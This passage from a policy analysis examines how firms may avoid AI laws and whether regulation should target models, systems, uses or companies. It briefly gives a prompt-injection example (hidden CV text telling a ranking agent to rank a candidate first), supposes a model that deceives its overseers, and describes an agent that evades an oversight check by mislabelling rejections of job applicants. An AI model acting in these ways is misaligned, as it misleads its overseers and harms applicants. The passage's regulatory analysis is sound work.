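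Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned in April that postponing the high-risk duties could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside them. This is a prediction, but the exemption for systems already on the market gives it a clear legal basis. The exemption also suggests that decomposition may be rare for now, because launching before December 2027 is a simpler way for a firm to escape the high-risk duties than dividing its product in three.

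Yew and colleagues expect some firms to add a person who nominally reviews the output (a "human veneer") and then argue that the product is no longer autonomous enough to be an AI system. That argument is unlikely to succeed in the EU because of how the Commission interprets autonomy. Adding a reviewer could work in New York City if the reviewer's opinion officially counted for more than the score.

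The table grades the evidence by the three facts an investigator would need.

| Evidence | Change in the product or its use | Legal motive | Risk unchanged | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer that kept its tools out of New York hiring | Yes, in where it used them | Yes, by its own account | No, for applicants in New York | Documented, but not arbitrage |
| 23 employers that said Local Law 144 did not apply | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fits avoidance, with innocent explanations |
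| Bias audits that employers paid for and did not publish | None known | Probably, to avoid lawsuits | Yes | Auditors' accounts of breaking the law, not avoiding it |
| Meta's exclusion of EU licensees | Yes, in who may use the models | Yes, but mainly data protection | Partly, as Europeans can use products built on them | Documented exclusion, with a better explanation than the AI Act |
| Tencent's exclusion of three markets | Yes, in where people may use the model | Not stated | No, if users obey the licence | Fits avoidance, with other explanations |
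| Google's and Apple's delays | Yes, in timing | Yes, under other laws | No, during the delay | Documented, but not about AI laws |
| Advice on wording and system boundaries; the human veneer | None shown | Yes | Unknown | Advice or prediction |

### Records that do not exist yet

From December 2027, providers that claim an exception for minor tasks under Article 6(3) will have to register their systems. In January, *AI developers set to see how to escape AI Act's tighter regime* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a controversy over a proposal to drop this requirement, but the requirement remains. Researchers will therefore have a list, which New York never created, of companies that say the strict rules don't apply to them. If one firm registered a parser and a summariser as exempt and sold both alongside a high-risk ranker, a regulator could start by asking about those systems.

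Until then, companies have no duty to document these claims, and there are no rulings on whether they are correct. Providers have not had to produce the technical files that would show where they drew a system's boundary. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Uuk reports that this duty also starts on 2 December 2027, and that deployers must send the results to the authorities. Because the assessments describe the process in which a deployer uses the system, they could reveal combinations of tools that would not appear in any vendor's file.

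More records exist for general-purpose models, but these records have a similar gap because companies don't have to notify the Commission about models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. To find out whether developers stay below the threshold deliberately, a researcher would look for unusually many models just under it and unusually few just over it.

That test is hard to run with so few models. Suppose developers had trained 40 models with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three would fall between 0.7 and 1.0 × 10^25, and about three between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^25. Even if five fell below the threshold and only one above, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine. The Commission also allows a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 0.8 × 10^25 could actually be above the threshold. A clear cluster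 below the threshold might still reflect budgets or the number of chips a company could get.

Notifications from downstream modifiers would be even less informative, because so few companies are likely to cross the one-third threshold that receiving none would be consistent with perfect compliance. None of the Commission's known inquiries so far has been about whether anyone manipulated a definition.

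Evidence is also limited elsewhere. Most of the American state laws have not taken effect yet, and in California a developer that stays below 10^26 operations doesn't have to tell the state. South Korea has a grace period for fines, so there are few decisions to study. China's internet regulator publishes lists of registered generative AI services, but like New York's published audits, these identify only the companies that came forward.

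Surveys and company filings are unlikely to show whether companies are avoiding the rules. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop to examine how the EU could make the Act easier to apply. Interviews are a sensible way to learn about paperwork, but a manager who had split a product to avoid testing would have little reason to mention it. Listed companies warn investors that AI rules may raise their costs, but seldom explain how they classified a particular product.

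Lawsuits may produce better evidence sooner, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two American cases, *Mobley v. Workday* and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, that test whether older laws on discrimination and consumer reports apply to the makers of hiring tools. Design records and emails from cases like these could show why vendors built their tools as they did, although neither case depends on whether a vendor divided its product.

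The absence of confirmed cases is strong evidence that companies aren't splitting products to avoid the rules only if someone would probably have noticed a case. If a hundred companies had split their products and each had a 1% chance of being exposed, there would still be a 37% chance that none had been. With a 10% chance each, at least one would almost certainly have been exposed. For high-risk systems in the EU, the chance of exposure is close to zero before December 2027, so the absence of cases there is hardly evidence at all. It is slightly stronger evidence in New York, where students, civil liberties researchers and state auditors have all investigated. But they mostly looked for missing audits, and an employer there can leave the law's scope by changing the weight it gives a score, without splitting a product.

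## Whether rules should attach to models, systems, uses or companies

Lawmakers can close a gap without proof that anyone has exploited it. Most proposals start by choosing whether to regulate the model, the assembled system, the use, or the company behind it. Existing laws already mix these targets. The EU sorts models by capability and systems mostly by use, Colorado regulates decisions about people, and California, New York and Illinois combine a model's training compute with its developer's revenue.

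### Models

Thousands of products can run on one model, so a developer that removes a dangerous ability from the model protects the people affected by all those products. Regulators can also identify the largest models fairly easily by their training compute, which correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. California's legislature used a compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

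*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this approach suited its time. Developers improved their models mostly by making the main training run bigger, which took scarce chips and energy. Governments could track who was using these and roughly predict what the next model could do.

The best-known critique is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

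Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any compute threshold raises. Suppose a training run fails after 2 × 10^25 operations, and the developer restarts it from an earlier checkpoint and finishes it with another 9 × 10^25. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the failed part counts. Two states that both set their threshold at 10^26 could treat the failed part differently, and the model would then be a frontier model in only one of them. What counts as training is even less clear if a model keeps learning after release.

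A law could instead impose duties based on the dangerous abilities themselves. But developers currently do much of the testing that reveals such abilities, and they would have a reason to stop testing if each discovery brought new duties.

### A sharper line between model and system

Sun and colleagues propose defining the terms first. They define a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. AI agents are therefore systems. The European Commission could adopt these definitions in guidelines without amending the AI Act.

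This would settle several disputes about components such as adapters and document databases. But Sun and colleagues don't try to settle how large a change must be to create a new model, and that threshold determines whether a company that fine-tunes a model has duties.

A clearer definition can also remove doubt that a gap exists. Sun and colleagues treat several trained parts as one model if the parts produce an answer together and can't do so separately. If a developer trains three specialised copies of a base model and sends each question to the most suitable one, each copy works by itself. The copies would therefore be three models, all below the threshold, and a regulator could no longer argue that they are one. Sun and colleagues would want legislators to deal with this openly, through a special provision, rather than by stretching the word "model". One such provision would add up the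 compute of all models sold as one product.

### Systems and the software that coordinates agents

People deal with finished products, which can behave very differently from the models inside them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The agent lost money at first, then did much better in the same offices with a newer model, better tools and a second agent as its "CEO". But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing the model alone could hardly have predicted both results.

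*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. An orchestrator splits a job into parts, picks an agent for each, passes information between them, settles contradictions and decides when to ask a person for approval. An orchestrator's mistake can spread to every agent it directs. For example, if it drops the "foreign degree" field when passing CVs to a ranking agent, that agent will produce a bad list even if it works correctly.

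They consider a new legal category for widely reused agents, which would give whoever assembles the agent duties like those for general-purpose models. Their examples include a "person evaluator" that schools, employers and hospitals could all plug into their own systems, and an agent that writes and installs security updates on computers worldwide. The security agent is the better example of the gap, because its use isn't on the EU's high-risk list and it could run on a model too small for the systemic-risk tier.

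Hacker and Holweg nevertheless see "no major urgency" for the new category. Most of the risk comes from the underlying model, in their view, and EU rules on cybersecurity and product liability cover part of the rest. An additional set of duties would also weigh on the many small companies that build agents. Their actual proposals for the AI Act are modest beside the "fundamental shift" they call for in their abstract:

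- Employers and other deployers of high-risk agents would have to review them at set minimum intervals and document the results.
- A company that turns a general agent into a medical or machinery product would clearly become its provider, even though sectoral law looks only at the original manufacturer's intention.
- Makers of general-purpose models would have to help a customer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

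The last of these would probably do the most good. An employer that repurposes a general agent for hiring is responsible for the quality of the agent's training data, which only the model's maker has seen, but negotiators removed model makers from the Act's duty to cooperate in such cases.

Rules for AI systems work badly when it is unclear where a system ends. Gardhouse and colleagues object to building regulation around discrete models or systems because this assumes that a product has clear limits and fairly stable risks once it is on sale. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more companies contribute, and interface, a think tank, adds that an agent's unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports the same weakness in eleven laws and policy frameworks from four continents, which largely fail to address how developers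 build agents.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* points out, for example, that the EU's list of attacks that high-risk systems must withstand reflects older threats such as poisoned training data, rather than instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A job applicant could hide such an instruction by writing "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page of their CV.

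### Uses

A rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether the decision came from a frontier model, a hand-written rule or a spreadsheet. A law that regulates the hiring decision can protect the applicant in all three cases, without anyone having to establish whether the software "infers". This approach also leaves developers free to experiment, so many people who worry about overregulating AI prefer it. Colorado's legislators chose it.

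Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulating uses is lighter in practice. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from early 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Legislators can exclude such cases one by one, as Colorado did with spell-checkers and databases, but they have to anticipate each one.

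Rules on uses are also a poor fit for dangers that arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive the people who oversee it, an employer that buys a product built on the model may be deceived too, and has little chance of noticing.

Agents add a further problem because they choose some of their uses themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests classifying individual actions as the agent proposes them. Software would look up the type of action, check the model's confidence and who is affected, and set the level of human oversight for that step. A general office agent could file invoices freely but would have to stop before rejecting 140 job applicants. The safeguard fails if the agent describes the rejections as "tidying the inbox" and the software relies on that description.

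### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies that develop the most advanced AI, perhaps five to ten in the United States. Their sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers, since a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous.

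A law that regulates companies can cover dangers that no single model creates, such as a saboteur on the staff, a stolen training method, or a weak model that has dangerous biological knowledge and works with a much more capable agent. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one. The company would report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in its models and systems, and separately before a decision likely to add a lot of risk.

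The choice of trigger affects which developers are covered. A developer that earns $300 million and spends $1.5 billion on research is too small for the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois, but the spending test would cover it. The same test would not cover a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for about $220 million and spent little on anything else.

Companies could try to divide the spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for a cloud company that finances an independent developer without controlling it.

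A more serious objection, in their view, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to it. They favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure over strict limits on who may possess powerful models, because such limits could threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international cooperation.

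The three state frontier laws already apply this idea in part. A model's training compute brings its developer under the law, but some duties concern the company's conduct, including how it uses models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that kind of combination a sensible intermediate step.

### Three test cases

Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it so that it no longer refuses requests, and publishes the result. Or suppose an employer connects a CV parser, a ranking agent and a scheduling agent, each from a different vendor. Or suppose a large developer uses an unreleased agent to write code for its next model.

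| What the law regulates | Fine-tuned frontier model | Three-vendor recruiting pipeline | Agent used only by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Covers the original developer, but not the firm if small changes don't count | Covers large models inside the agents, but not the combined ranking | Covered if duties start with training, not if they start with release |
| System | Covers products built on the model, but not the published weights | Covered if the law says who must test the combination | Covered if a company's own use counts |
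| Use | Covered only once someone uses it in a listed field | Covers the employer, however many vendors there are | Not covered, unless AI research is a listed use |
| Company | Covers the original developer if it is large enough, but not the firm | Does not cover the employer or small vendors | Covered |

Rules that attach to companies are easiest to apply to an AI agent that its developer uses internally. They cover the agent without any argument over whether it has been placed on the market or qualifies for a research exemption, and the developer is the only party that can monitor what the agent does.

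A rule on the use of the hiring pipeline would let applicants ask the employer for an explanation, but an employer with twenty staff can't test how three agents work together. Hacker and Holweg's focus on orchestration suggests a way to divide the responsibility. If one vendor sells the software that directs the other agents, the rule could require that vendor to test the combinations it supports. If the employer's own engineers connected the agents, the employer would remain responsible for testing them.

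None of the four approaches works well for the fine-tuned model. The firm that modified it is too small for a company rule, the change used too little compute to meet a threshold, and a criminal who downloads the result will ignore rules on use. Once copies are circulating, authorities can punish people who misuse them but can't recall the model. The most useful duty therefore probably falls on the original developer, which can decide not to publish the weights if the safeguards prove too easy to remove.

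A legislator who wants to cover all three cases therefore needs more than one trigger. The EU has come closest to this, which is partly why its companies complain about overlapping duties.

### Broad definitions or heavy duties

Legislators can define AI broadly and ask little of most companies, or define it narrowly and ask a lot. The usual objection to a broad definition is that it burdens ordinary software. Even a company with no duties has to work out that it has none. If a business runs sixty programs and its lawyer needs two hours to review each, the review takes 120 hours, and the business may learn that only two of the programs carry duties.

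Supporters of a broad definition reply that tiers of regulation can make up for its breadth. Sun and colleagues draw on legal scholarship that recommends putting the outer boundary in the statute and the detailed tiers in secondary rules, which a regulator can update without new legislation. But they also want the definition to exclude systems that the law isn't meant to govern.

The reply is stronger when a company can easily recognise its tier. With a list of sensitive uses, the lawyer can rule out most of the sixty programs in an afternoon. A test such as "materially influences a decision" takes longer to apply, because the answer depends on how staff use each program. HB 1709 would have attached heavy duties to a vague test, the worst combination for ordinary businesses.

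A drawback of narrow definitions is that they give companies good reason to fight over them or to redesign products around them. In the EU, for example, a lender's regression formula carries either all of the high-risk duties or none, depending on whether it meets the definition. Colorado's definition is broad enough to cover the formula, but nobody there has to test it for bias.

Legislators could avoid both problems by applying inexpensive duties widely and expensive ones narrowly. Telling people that software helped to make a decision about them, and keeping a record of its use, costs little enough to require even when the software is a spreadsheet. Independent testing is expensive and should be required only for products that can do serious harm. A company near the boundary would then gain less by crossing it.

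### Prospects for a common definition

The OECD, whose wording most AI laws borrow, has begun similar work on defining agents. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which it published in February 2026, compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. All 18 sources it reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The agents in these definitions largely fit the OECD's definition of an AI system, which supports the Commission's view that the AI Act already covers them.

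The paper separates "AI agents", which use tools to pursue goals with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", which usually means several coordinated agents working on complex goals over long periods. It also describes four levels of autonomy. At the first level, the system only recommends actions. At the second, it acts if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts on its own.

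These levels could be more useful to legislators than another definition. The EU's definition covers systems with any degree of autonomy, so it doesn't distinguish between a system that ranks applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects them automatically. A law could require closer monitoring at the two upper levels. That requirement would have to depend on the product's settings, because an employer can move an agent up a level by switching off an approval button. A manager who approves everything without reading it has the same effect.

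In its summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD says future typologies could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, but it has not proposed a legal category. Delegations from sixteen countries contributed to the paper, including Brazil, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

A common definition of agents would probably help less than its supporters hope, judging by what happened with "AI system". The EU and Texas define that term in very similar words, yet the recruiting firm must test its agent under only one of the two laws. California uses much the same words to define models. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a frontier model but still differ on whether a company's intentions make it a frontier developer. A definition settles only whether a product is the kind of thing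 the law covers, and leaves open the company's role and tier, which event triggers its duties, and where the law applies.

Governments might achieve more by agreeing on how to measure compute. If they counted failed runs, synthetic data and later fine-tuning in the same way, a developer could calculate one compute figure and compare it with every threshold, even if the EU kept its threshold at 10^25 and the American states kept theirs at 10^26.

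Mutual recognition, under which one government accepts another's checks, works only if both require similar checks. South Korea could accept an EU assessment of the recruiting agent as proof of testing, but Colorado has no testing duty that the assessment could satisfy. Companies might also take their products to the least demanding authority unless governments first agreed on a minimum standard.

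The prospects are better for large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that frontier AI rules rely on similar methods, such as published safety plans and risk assessments, but differ on what they govern. Regulators in the EU, California and New York could accept the same safety plan from a developer that all three cover. They would also have to reconcile their deadlines for reporting incidents. New York's is 72 hours, while those in California and the EU's code of practice vary with severity.

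The US Congress could replace the state definitions with a single federal one. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that Congress is considering many measures, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. A federal law would spare developers from following definitions that differ between states, but if it barred states from adding rules, no state could fill a gap in its definitions.
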